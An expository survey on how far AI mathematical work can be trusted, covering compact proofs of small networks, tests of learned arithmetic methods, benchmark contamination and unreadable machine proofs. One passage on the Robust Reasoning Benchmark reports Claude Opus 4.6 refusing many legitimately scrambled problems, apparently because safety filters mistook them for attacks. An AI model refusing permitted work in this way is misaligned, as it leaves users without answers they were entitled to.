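The networks are almost always right, so the gap between 70% and 99.9% comes from the proof. The proof has to assume the most harmful possible values for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose a calculation contains 100 unexplained errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. Their total is typically about 0.1 if the signs are random, but the proof has to allow for a total of 1 if nobody can rule out that all the signs agree. When several stages of a network each multiply the allowance by ten in this way, it soon exceeds the right answer's lead over the other answers.

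The product of the matrices that determine attention is very close to a simple pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. Its strongest component is about 620 times as large as the next. Approximating each matrix separately would take less computation than multiplying them out. But when Gross and colleagues allowed for the worst way the separate errors could combine, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

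A path through the network can have a negligible effect on accuracy and still greatly weaken the guarantee. One such path takes the last number straight to the output, bypassing attention. With a crude limit on the error in approximating this path, the guaranteed accuracy was 0.0003%. A better limit raised it to 63% for about the same amount of computation.

In AXRP's *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, Gross says he has not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling up such proofs. He suggests making networks easier to verify by altering them so that features that work well on average work systematically. The existing proofs also have a gap because they reason about exact real numbers while a computer rounds, and the 2024 paper leaves the effect of rounding to future work.

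### The middle layer as numerical integration

When Zhong and colleagues gave their pizza account of modular addition, they knew what went into the layer of neurons and what came out, because they had tried every input, but they did not know how the neurons converted one into the other. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined pizza networks that add modulo 59 and concluded that this layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles.

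The area is given by an exact identity. If w_k is the angle for one step at frequency k, and ReLU is the rule that replaces negative values with zero, then

∫ ReLU[cos(w_k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(w_k c + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w_k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full turn, from −π to π. The right-hand side is the clock score for the candidate answer c, apart from the factor ⅔. (The pizza score has another factor, which depends on a − b, but it is the same for every neuron.) Each neuron has its own angle φ and contributes one rectangle, whose height is the value of the curve at that angle and whose width comes from the neuron's weights. The 512 neurons divide into groups, one for each main frequency, and the angles within a group are spread roughly evenly around the circle.

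To bound the error, Yip and colleagues first set aside a part of the curve that contributes nothing to the area. The remaining curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so within 0.03 of a neuron's angle its height changes by at most 0.06. For a rectangle 0.06 wide and centred on that angle, the error in the area is at most 0.06²/2, or 0.0018. This calculation doesn't involve a or b, so going through the neurons once gives a limit that holds for every input. They also added an allowance for neurons whose weights don't quite fit the formula.

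For the four frequencies in their main network, the proved limits were between 48% and 70% of the area's typical size, while the actual errors were 3% to 5%. Any limit below 100% shows that the rectangles carry some information about the area, but these limits are more than ten times too large. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, so their errors partly cancel, and the group had no efficient way to account for this. The result limits the error of one layer but doesn't prove how often the network adds correctly.

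Most neurons also carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. The work showed that this wave helps the network avoid mistakes, because it favours the right answer when the two inputs are almost opposite each other on the circle, where the pizza score is nearly useless. An explanation that dismissed the wave as noise would have missed this.

### Testing rival explanations

A proof can show that an explanation is incomplete even when the network's accuracy is already known. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine permutations of five objects. There are 120 such permutations, which make 14,400 pairs. The researchers used their explanation to build an idealised version of each network. For every pair, they compared the right answer's lead in the idealised network with the largest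 possible difference between the two networks' scores. If the lead is larger, the real network must be right about that pair.

The idealised network treats all pairs symmetrically, so running it once gives the lead for every pair. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but for about half of all the networks the bound was close to zero. Inspection showed that many of the networks with near-zero bounds did not work as the explanation described.

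An earlier explanation that had seemed plausible gave a bound of zero for every network. Intervening on the networks had not exposed its weakness. When Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the explanation could not fit, the results still seemed to support it. A bound of zero doesn't refute an explanation, however, because the proof may have used too pessimistic an estimate at some step. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the method more generally as a way to grade explanations of a mechanism, by both how tight the bound is and how little computation it takes.

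### Larger networks and weaker guarantees

Some later work proves that a simplified description matches a network, without proving that the network's answers are right. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a small set of components that can stand in for a whole image-recognition network. Their software proves that the two give nearly the same output for every input in a continuous region around chosen images. When researchers had instead picked the components by testing samples, tiny changes to the image could break the match.

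In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply similar methods to language models. Researchers often identify a model's features using a second network that imitates it, as Lindsey and colleagues did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ladner and Althoff prove limits on how much such an imitation can differ from a layer of the original when someone replaces words with synonyms. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the gap was substantial in every layer and larger in the later ones. Retraining one imitation to be easier to verify cut the proved limit by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to stay among the top 20. The proofs cover one layer at a time, and the method can't yet verify a whole language model.

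Another option is to give up worst-case proof. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. They follow the average, spread and finer statistics of the network's activity from layer to layer. In some tests this was over 100 times better than random sampling with the same amount of computation, and its advantage grew for rarer events. The result is still an estimate that can be wrong, and the networks were untrained, with random weights.

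### A network built for a finite check

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) avoids having to explain the network. The system gives a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, a grid of squares to calculate on, like a page of a school exercise book. At each step, a conventional program shows the model three squares. The model returns a digit, a carry and the next operation, and the program writes these down and moves on. The model sees nothing else, not even its own earlier steps.

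A sum of any length then consists of situations from the same small set. Column addition has 242, since each of the two main squares can hold one of ten digits or be blank, and there is either a carry or none. All the procedures together, including long division and square roots, involve 2,446. Testing the model on all of them takes 3.5 minutes on a laptop, and it gets every one right.

Mohsenvand proved in Lean that this is enough for calculations of any length. If the first step is right, the grid looks as it would in a correct calculation, so the next three squares are also among the situations already checked, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. The argument fails for a model that can read its earlier steps, as ordinary language models do when they reason in writing. Mohsenvand proved that no finite set of tests is enough in that case, because a model could pass them all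 and still go wrong on a longer calculation.

The guarantee also allows for rounding. On the laptop, the right output scored at least 3.02 points higher than any other in every situation, so it still has the highest score if every score changes by less than 1.51. Processing several situations together changed scores by at most 1.09. Storing the weights less precisely can change scores far more. In an earlier version, it turned some leads of 9.4 points into deficits of 8.9, so the check has to run on the version of the model that people will use.

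On 220 long sums and products, Sketchpad got all of them right and GPT-6.1 Sol got 217. But people supplied Sketchpad's procedures, so the approach offers no way to certify a method that a network has invented. The Lean proof also doesn't cover the program that lays out the problem and moves the view, so the guarantee depends on that program being correct.

### A guarantee or a certificate for each answer

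For most mathematical work, a certificate for each answer is more useful than a guarantee about the network. Checking a greatest common divisor with its two multipliers takes a few multiplications and divisions, however large or opaque the network that found it. A network with a 95% guarantee could still be wrong on 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the user would not know which ones unless the proof recorded the inputs it covers. For a research proof, running the kernel on each result is far more practical than proving a theorem about the network's billions of weights.

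A guarantee about a network requires an exact definition of a right answer, which is as demanding as designing the verifier that each kind of certificate needs. An ordinary program could calculate the answers in the arithmetic and permutation tasks above, so the proofs are useful mainly for testing explanations and developing the method.

A guarantee about the network would still be useful when someone needs a correct answer by a deadline. A verifier can reject wrong answers, but it can't ensure that the network will find a right one in time. Someone who relies on the network to keep producing answers needs to know how often it will succeed, including on inputs too rare to appear in tests.

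A guarantee would also be useful when the network does the checking. An AI grader that accepts a written proof usually gives no certificate for its verdict. Nobody has an exact definition of a sound written proof, so nobody can yet state a theorem that the grader is always right. Narrower properties are easier to state, for example that consistently renaming the variables in a proof never changes the verdict. But current verification methods cannot prove even that for a large language model.

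## Testing how far an unfamiliar method holds

Without a theorem about a network, the main evidence for its reliability is its score on problems with known answers. Such a score is harder to interpret than a person's. Someone who can add 4,827 and 3,596 on paper can also add 20 and 30, because both sums use the same procedure. The usual mistakes, such as forgetting a carry, become more likely as the sums get longer. A learned procedure may fail on different problems than a person would. A network can get 99% of random test problems right and still fail on every problem in some group that looks no harder than the rest.

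### Greatest common divisors from a short list

Charton trained small transformers to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to a million. Each network received the numbers as digits in some base and output the answer without intermediate steps. In base 10, the best network was right for 84.7% of random pairs.

A test on random pairs of integers mostly covers small divisors. About 61% of such pairs have no common divisor above 1, and only about one pair in 950 has 24 as its greatest common divisor. Charton therefore made a second test in which every greatest common divisor from 1 to 100 was equally common. The base-10 network correctly identified only 13 of the 100 values.

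Those 13 values are the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25, up to 100. The network almost always gave the largest of these values that divides both numbers in a pair. For example, the greatest common divisor of 480,024 (24 × 20,001) and 720,048 (24 × 30,002) is 24. None of the 13 values is a multiple of 3, so the largest that divides both numbers is 8, which is the answer the network gave for test pairs of this kind. It gave 1 when the right answer was 7.

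The list depends on the base because the last digits of a number in base 10 show whether it is divisible by 2 or 5, but not whether it is divisible by 3. In base 31 the network identified only 1 and 31, yet it was right for 61.3% of random pairs, about as often as a program that always printed 1.

The wrong answer 8 does divide both numbers, but no pair of multipliers could certify it as the greatest common divisor.

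Charton also varied the training examples. In the first mix, 90% of the numbers were above 100,000, so pairs like 6 and 9 rarely appeared. The second mix had as many one-digit numbers as six-digit ones, and the third also included more pairs with large common divisors. Each entry below gives the accuracy on random pairs, then how many of the values from 1 to 100 the network could identify.

| Base | First mix | Second mix | Third mix |
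|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6%, 7 | 94.4%, 25 | 16.5%, 17 |
| 10 | 84.7%, 13 | 97.6%, 48 | 94.3%, 65 |
| 11 | 61.8%, 2 | 97.4%, 43 | 94.5%, 57 |
| 30 | 94.7%, 27 | 98.2%, 56 | 95.8%, 72 |
| 420 | 96.8%, 38 | 98.1%, 59 | 96.4%, 88 |
| 1000 | 84.7%, 14 | 99.1%, 71 | 97.9%, 91 |

In base 420, the network trained on the third mix could identify more than twice as many values as the one trained on the first, but it was slightly less accurate on random pairs. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore have favored the worse network. In base 2, the third mix contained so few pairs with no common divisor above 1 that the network never learned the most common answer, 1.

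### Long Collatz steps

*Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) uses a harder function based on the Collatz procedure, the subject of Kumar's false disproof. The function, called a "long Collatz step", repeatedly replaces an odd number n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves it until the result is odd again. For example, 7 becomes 11, 17, 26 and then 13, in three upward steps and one halving. The networks had to give the final number directly, for odd starting numbers up to a trillion.

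Charton and Narayanan trained one network for each base from 2 to 57. The networks for bases 16, 24 and 32 reached 99.7% accuracy, while those for bases 11 and 3 reached 37% and 25%. Many of the others scored around 55%, 71% or 81%, and networks with about the same score mostly succeeded on the same inputs.

The networks learned odd numbers in groups, each needing the same number of upward steps and halvings. They were nearly always right on the groups they had learned and almost never right on the others. A quarter of odd numbers need one upward step and one halving, and the base-3 network had learned only these. An eighth need two upward steps and one halving, and the base-11 network had learned these too, which accounts for its 37%. The last binary digits of the starting number show both counts. For example, 7 is 111 in binary, and its three final 1s mean three upward steps. This helps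 to explain why even bases, and especially powers of two, worked best.

Charton and Narayanan worked out what the networks were doing from their errors. The right answer is always odd, but a quarter of the base-27 network's answers were even, and these made up 88% of its errors. Random guesses would be even only about half the time. About three quarters of the wrong answers were exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of two times the right answer. In those cases the network had done the multiplication correctly but stopped halving too soon. Starting from 53, for example, one upward step gives 80, and four halvings give 40, 20, 10 and 5. The base-27 network's rule allows at most three halvings after a single upward step, so it gives 10.

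Even the best networks failed on some numbers. The base-24 network never gave the right answer when the starting number needed 11 or more upward steps, which happens when the number is one less than a multiple of 2,048. Only one odd number in 1,024 has this form, so the failure barely lowers the 99.7% accuracy.

Showing rare cases more often in training had helped with common divisors, but here it made the networks with odd bases much less accurate. With base 27, accuracy fell from about 72% to about 1%. A tester therefore can't assume that a change which makes one learned method more reliable will do the same for another.

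The rules that Charton and Narayanan found predict most of the networks' answers, including the wrong ones, but they don't explain how a network that reads base-27 digits works out a number's last binary digits. Nobody knows how it does this. When Charton and Narayanan trained networks only to convert numbers between bases, nearly all failed.

### Small changes to an integral

In 2019, Lample and Charton trained a network to integrate. On its three published test sets, its first ten guesses included a correct integral for 95.6% to 99.6% of problems. In *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) then made small changes to problems the network could solve.

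The network integrated 30 cos 39x correctly. For 17 cos 83x it gave (1/17) sin 83x instead of (17/83) sin 83x. Its first guess was wrong for 28% of problems of this form with coefficients up to 100, although such numbers were common in its training data. It made no mistakes when integrating multiples of x or of a logarithm.

The network also failed to combine results. It could integrate x²⁰⁹ and x⁷⁶⁴ separately, but for their sum it gave x²⁰⁵/205. When Welleck and colleagues added pairs of powers that the network could integrate one at a time, its first answer was wrong for 85% of the sums, and all of its first 50 answers were wrong for 71%. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a student who can integrate both terms can integrate their sum, but the network had not learned this general rule.

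The model's confidence also didn't indicate when it was wrong. On a set of simple exponential problems where all of its top 500 guesses were wrong, it gave its first guess an average probability of 94%. Differentiating the answer would still catch all of these mistakes.

### How to test an unfamiliar method

These experiments suggest a procedure for testing a system whose method nobody knows:

1. Sample outside the training distribution, and report the results for each type of problem separately. The integration network's first guess was wrong for 1.6% of problems with up to 15 operations, the range it was trained on, and for 59% of problems with 35.

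2. Change how the problem is written without changing its answer, for example by using another number base, renaming the variables or rewording the question. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven types of alteration to 100 school problems, each at several levels of severity, and checks that the altered problems are still valid.

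3. Check the answers against known identities, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. Tripling two numbers should triple their greatest common divisor. Charton's base-10 network fails this test, because when it correctly answers 8 for a pair, it still answers 8 after both numbers are tripled. Other identities would miss the fault. Replacing b with a + b doesn't change the greatest common divisor of a and b, and it wouldn't change the network's answer either, even when that answer is wrong.

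4. Search for failures deliberately. Welleck and colleagues wrote a program that makes random changes to problems, keeps those the network gets wrong, groups similar ones together and starts again from a varied selection. It discovered that the network could integrate 2x⁴² + 21 but not 2x⁴² + 22. It even found constants the network couldn't integrate. For −104 the network gave x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625. A search like this shows where failures occur, but not how common they are.

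5. Sort the errors by structure, as Charton and Narayanan did by dividing wrong answers by right ones. If a pattern appears, use it to predict the answers to new problems, including the wrong answers, and test those predictions.

### What 300 successes establish

Suppose a system solves 300 problems, drawn independently and at random, without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls below 5% when p is above about 1%, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%.

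The bound applies only to the distribution that the test problems came from. The base-24 Collatz network has a failure rate of about 0.3% on random odd numbers, so it has a 41% chance of passing 300 random tests without an error. There is a 75% chance that none of the 300 numbers is one less than a multiple of 2,048. A user who needed only such numbers could get only wrong answers, even after a test with no errors.

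The trials must also be independent. Ten versions each of 30 problems make 300 trials, but if a system tends to solve all ten versions of a problem or none, we learn little more about new problems than we would from 30 trials. The bound for 30 trials is about 10%.

### Altered competition problems in 2026

Language models may have seen published competition problems and their solutions in training. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) demonstrated the effect of this exposure by deliberately training a model on Putnam problems. The model's score on 100 of the original problems rose from 23% to 80%, but its score on altered versions rose only from 12% to 33%.

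Newer models also show signs of recall. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's Sonnet models, set to low effort, correctly answered two problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, using about ten tokens each, too few for any hidden reasoning. The model used 755 and 1,627 tokens on the problems in the same positions in the 2026 competition, which was held after its training data ended.

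Some older weaknesses have largely gone. Changing the names and numbers in school word problems used to lower models' scores, but in *Reasoning, Code, or Both* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 1.3 percentage points on such changes when it reasoned in words. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues altered AIME problems much more severely, for instance by reversing the words or writing the text up and down the columns of a grid, and told the models how to decode them. The average loss was 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but around 50% for some smaller open models. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer, which is a practical problem but little evidence about its mathematical ability. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack.

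*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that renaming the variables in Putnam problems made little difference, while changing the mathematical parameters lowered the scores of OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 by 13 to 15 points. The new parameters may have made some problems harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had memorized the originals. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may lose less.

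On individual problems, small changes can still sharply lower a model's success rate. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, turn olympiad problems into templates. One is a geometry problem with the triangle's side lengths left blank, along with a short program that calculates the answer for any suitable lengths. Rewording this problem lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 100% to 60%, and typing errors in another lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. They chose these examples to show that large drops happen, so the figures aren't averages. Entrants in the competition try to predict from a model's internal activity whether its success on a problem will survive such changes. On a small model, an early method based on signs of the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

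*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports another weakness in language models, which still frequently claim to prove plausible research statements that are false, even though GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. A test containing only true statements would not reveal this weakness.

A correct answer can also come from a method that works only on special cases. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) attributed between 8.2% and 44.1% of the correct answers from various leading models to invalid shortcuts. They used an AI judge that agreed with experts about 75% of the time. One model, asked for six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product, took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended derivation, but the answer is certainly correct,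 since a number has only one prime factorization. Their objection matters for reliability, because the method would fail if the primes were far apart.

Testing models on new competitions prevents them from recalling solutions seen in training. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) reports that the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad took place after the training cutoffs of all five models it tested. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems, while the weaker models failed Problem 3 in all 18 of their runs with AI agents. Solving all six is strong evidence of ability, but six problems are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of olympiad problems, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be 39%.

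## Correct proofs that nobody yet understands

A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true without showing why. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that mathematicians know the proof is correct but "just don't know what the proof is". Almost all of them already believed the hypothesis was true. James Maynard, of Oxford, said in a press report reproduced on the blog Off the Kuff that they really wanted to know why.

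### What a certified proof may lack

Klowden and Tao use "penumbra" for the informal knowledge that surrounds a proof, such as why the argument works, whether it extends to other problems and how someone could rebuild it from basic principles. People usually include some of this when they write proofs. A system trained only for formal correctness is not rewarded for including it, and may produce what Klowden and Tao call "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but teach the reader very little.

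*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), an essay based on a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, divides problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest it, and putting the result in textbooks with what Tao calls "its right proof rather than its first proof". AI speeds up the early stages much more than the late ones, so Tao expects "proof indigestion", in which verified proofs pile up faster than anyone can absorb them.

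Tao also thinks an explanation can be too polished. Human authors leave signs of where they had difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, which help readers see where to slow down. As a young mathematician, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's hard papers and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

The later stages can matter a great deal. In 1824, for example, Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of degree five. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which welcomes AI proofs, points out that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's argument, while Évariste Galois's framework for the same subject transformed algebra.

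De Toffoli and Duede object to unintelligible proofs because, in their view, a proof gives readers a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle they can check the proof themselves. They accept that in practice mathematicians often trust results from other fields. Someone who reruns a Lean proof doesn't have to take its author's word either, but does have to trust software, and can repeat the check without being able to judge the argument.

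*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) goes further, arguing that a sound AI proof has no value unless it stimulates mathematicians the way other mathematicians' work does. This seems too strong. Gary Miller's test for prime numbers relies on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, so a correct proof of the hypothesis would help anyone who uses the test, even if nobody understood the proof.

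Other mathematicians would accept a certified result now and expect the explanation to follow. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) describes this side of the argument over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Scott Armstrong and Timothy Gowers held that the only change was that people would understand the proof some weeks after its discovery instead of before. Levent Doğan, of Munich, asked why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. In reply, the essay denies making that assumption and argues only that acceptance should wait for the explanation.

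Waiting for an explanation before accepting a proof is reasonable if "acceptance" means putting the proof in textbooks. Waiting is harder to defend if acceptance means believing the theorem, because a missing explanation is no evidence that several independent checkers have all failed. According to the press report on Off the Kuff, Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without fully understanding it. Conrad's objection is about how mathematicians should behave, and it would stand even if the proof were correct.

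### Shortening and explaining machine proofs

The right expert can understand a machine's proof within a few days if the machine supplies it in writing. OpenAI emailed its counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture to the mathematician Will Sawin at the start of a weekend. By Monday he had decided to write a paper improving it, according to Gizmodo's *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture*.

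The quasi-Riemann hypothesis took longer. The non-trivial zeros of the zeta function all have real part between 0 and 1, and under the full Riemann hypothesis that real part is always exactly ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that a strip of fixed width next to each edge contains no zeros. Before October 2026, the best known zero-free strip narrowed as the imaginary part grew, as Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) explains. OpenAI's model produced one manuscript that rules out zeros with real part above 7/8 and another with the weaker limit of 11/12.

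Specialists who reviewed the work broadly agreed that it was correct but disliked reading it. Maksym Radziwiłł, of New York University, called the papers horribly written and said any mathematics journal would reject them at once. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that within weeks he had reduced a 49-page paper to half a page. (Hindustan Times gives 199 pages for the AI-generated paper, perhaps because there was more than one manuscript.) Half a page can only be an outline for people who know the field, and Radziwiłł knew it unusually well. According to kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, the work drew on techniques Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn had developed earlier.

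Computer scientists simplified two machine proofs that autumn. The Exponential Time Hypothesis said that 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, takes exponential time to solve. After OpenAI's AI refuted it in October, researchers posted simpler refutations within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). In the same month, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a faster algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. They had simplified and strengthened a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model. Simplifying a proof also helps check the result, because a mistake in a step that the new proof avoids can no longer affect it.

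The Riemann proof was much harder to work with because Alpöge had released no written version. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published two shorter versions of the code, which was originally 17 million lines long. Techno-Science reports that the more readable version has about 300,000 lines and the more compact one about 76,000, without comments and blank lines.

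Shortening a formal proof is safer than shortening a written one, because software can check the proof after every cut. It also requires little human understanding of the proof. Most of the original length was evidently waste, and Alpöge acknowledges that the code contains many unnecessary developments.

The explanation has come more slowly. Michael Rubinstein, who also rechecked the compact code, used Claude, Codex and Gemini to draft one. The second version, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long. Superinteressante reports that a central step still depended on 13 assumptions that the draft did not prove. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that by about the start of December, Rubinstein had set out the basic argument in 15 steps and two other expositions had appeared, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI wrote much of both, and no independent person had yet reviewed either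 in full.

The main idea has begun to emerge. In the note that thezvi quotes, Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who worked on an analogue of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method shows that a set of points is small by using the fact that a non-zero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeated roots as often as they occur. If someone can construct a non-zero polynomial of degree 1,000 that has each point as a root 20 times over, the set has at most 1,000/20 = 50 points.

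Differentiating a polynomial shows whether a root is repeated. Whole numbers have no derivative, which is why Alpöge says that multiplicity is hard to find there. According to Root.cz's summary of Rubinstein's account, the proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but also limited in size, two properties that conflict. For example, a whole number between minus a million and a million that is divisible by 2²⁰ (1,048,576) must be 0. This outline is far from a proof, but it suggests that the difficulty lies in making the objects divisible enough while keeping them small.

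### How foreign are the methods?

In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. For each one, they gave the model only the statement and the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could cite. They then compared the models' citations with Euclid's in Thomas Heath's English translation.

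Li and colleagues measured the overlap between two proofs' citations by dividing the number of items both proofs cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The average overlap was about 0.68 between runs of Claude Opus 4.6, and about 0.37 between those runs and Euclid. Roughly 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of Euclid's. They describe the AI style as "building from the ground up", because the models tend to rebuild an argument from basic facts where Euclid cites a later theorem.

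Part of this difference comes from the set-up, because the models had to list everything they used, whereas Euclid often uses a definition without mentioning it. An AI judge, whose work experts partly checked, found that about 68% of Opus's proofs followed Euclid's line of argument in more or less detail, about 5% had identical citations, and 27% took a different route. The share that took a different route was 7% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 35% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus's share rose from 10% for the propositions with the shortest human proofs to 69% for those with the longest. If that trend continues beyond Euclid, research proofs should differ more, but the models were proving ancient theorems that were almost certainly in their training data.

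Aryal studied OpenAI's formal proofs of new results and measured, among other things, how well they avoid repetition. If the same 50-step argument occurs three times in a proof, the author can prove it once as a lemma and cite it three times. OpenAI's proofs achieve 31% of the savings that Aryal's method finds, compared with 73% for Mathlib and 61% for two human research efforts. Automated tactics cause some of the gap, because they write out repetitive steps that no author can tidy. Among proofs that don't use such tactics, the figures are 55%, 86% and 82%.

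When a lemma is missing, the reader loses a marker of an idea that the argument uses more than once. But Aryal's measures can't show whether the ideas are new. He compares proofs of different theorems by removing the subject matter and keeping only the form of each step, so a brilliant argument and a routine one could look the same.

The best evidence on that question so far is what specialists say. Jonathan Keating, of Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the quasi-Riemann proof uses many things that people had toyed with but not put together. An OpenAI paper on group theory stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, of Cambridge, by constructing a group that simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way. Scientific American reports that the paper seemed less novel once he and his colleagues had studied it as they would a human one.

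The Riemann proof may be different. At first glance, Keating thought it used "completely different ingredients" from the quasi-Riemann one. Superinteressante quotes Tao as saying that it seems to use the full power of arithmetic geometry and of modern work on the Langlands programme, a set of conjectures linking distant parts of mathematics. If so, many of the ingredients are human theories, and the unfamiliar part is how the proof combines them. Maynard thinks it is too early to say how much of the proof is new theory and how much is existing technique.

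Sometimes a proof is hard to follow because of how the AI wrote it. In August, Youness Lamzouri, of the University of Lorraine, spent two hours on a paper by Claude about a related problem and gave up, saying there was something in it but it was too complicated and "not human". Bryce Kerr, of the University of New South Wales, doesn't read such papers directly. Superinteressante reports that he asks an AI system for the new ideas and the overall picture, then tries to fill in the details himself.

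### Does understanding catch errors?

Reading a proof can reveal that the statement it proves is the wrong one. In an example from Klowden and Tao, an AI system asked about Fermat's Last Theorem allows the numbers to be zero and returns a certified proof that the theorem is false. Anyone who reads the proof will see that it amounts to 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. A careful reader could find the same mistake from the formal statement alone, but the proof makes it obvious.

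People who understand a proof can also test a deep result as a whole. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn found a function that has the same kind of symmetry as the zeta function but has zeros off the line where the Riemann hypothesis would put them. A valid proof of the hypothesis must therefore use some property that their function lacks, such as the zeta function's connection with prime numbers. Someone who understands the proof can check where it uses such a property. If a certified proof used only the symmetry, either the formal definition would be wrong or the checkers would have failed. No kernel performs this test, because the test compares the theorem with a result that the proof never mentions.

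But experts who understand an argument can still miss its errors. Quanta Magazine describes how an AI constructed an object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. Mathematicians now think the paper was wrong, though its readers had apparently believed it for about 30 years.

Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis is a recent test of how well people can check a proof by reading it. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the manuscript on the same day Alpöge released his code. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years. Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral supervisor, spent months examining it and called it credible and free of major gaps. Masullo said it was "in no way" fit for submission, and many specialists preferred to wait, partly because an earlier attempt of his had failed. Understanding AI reported in late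 November that mathematicians were still working through it.

For a short time there were two candidate proofs. Experts were still checking the one they could read, while the other had been checked by software but was unreadable. The software-checked proof was by far the safer to believe. The Lean project on Masullo's draft showed that the draft relied on a step equivalent to the hypothesis, which Conrad had evidently not discovered in months of reading. The readers' work still mattered because, although Lean can show that a step has no proof, somebody has to recognise that the missing step is as hard as the whole problem and not a gap that another week would fill.

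### Repairing and reusing a proof

Klowden and Tao argue that a clear strategy makes a proof easier to repair, and the history of Fermat's Last Theorem supports this. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a referee's questions exposed a gap. The next year, Wiles and Richard Taylor got around the gap by returning to an approach Wiles had abandoned. Someone who knew only which line had failed would have had little idea where to look for a fix.

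Even a certified proof needs maintenance. When Aryal moved several collections of formal proofs to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib, 67% of the theorems in one set of AI-written olympiad solutions stopped compiling, compared with 20% in an AI-written project on sphere packing and about 5% in a large human-written project. The collections started from different versions and longer proofs break more often, so these figures don't show that AI proofs are inherently more fragile. AI systems can also repair the broken proofs, and Lean's kernel checks the result.

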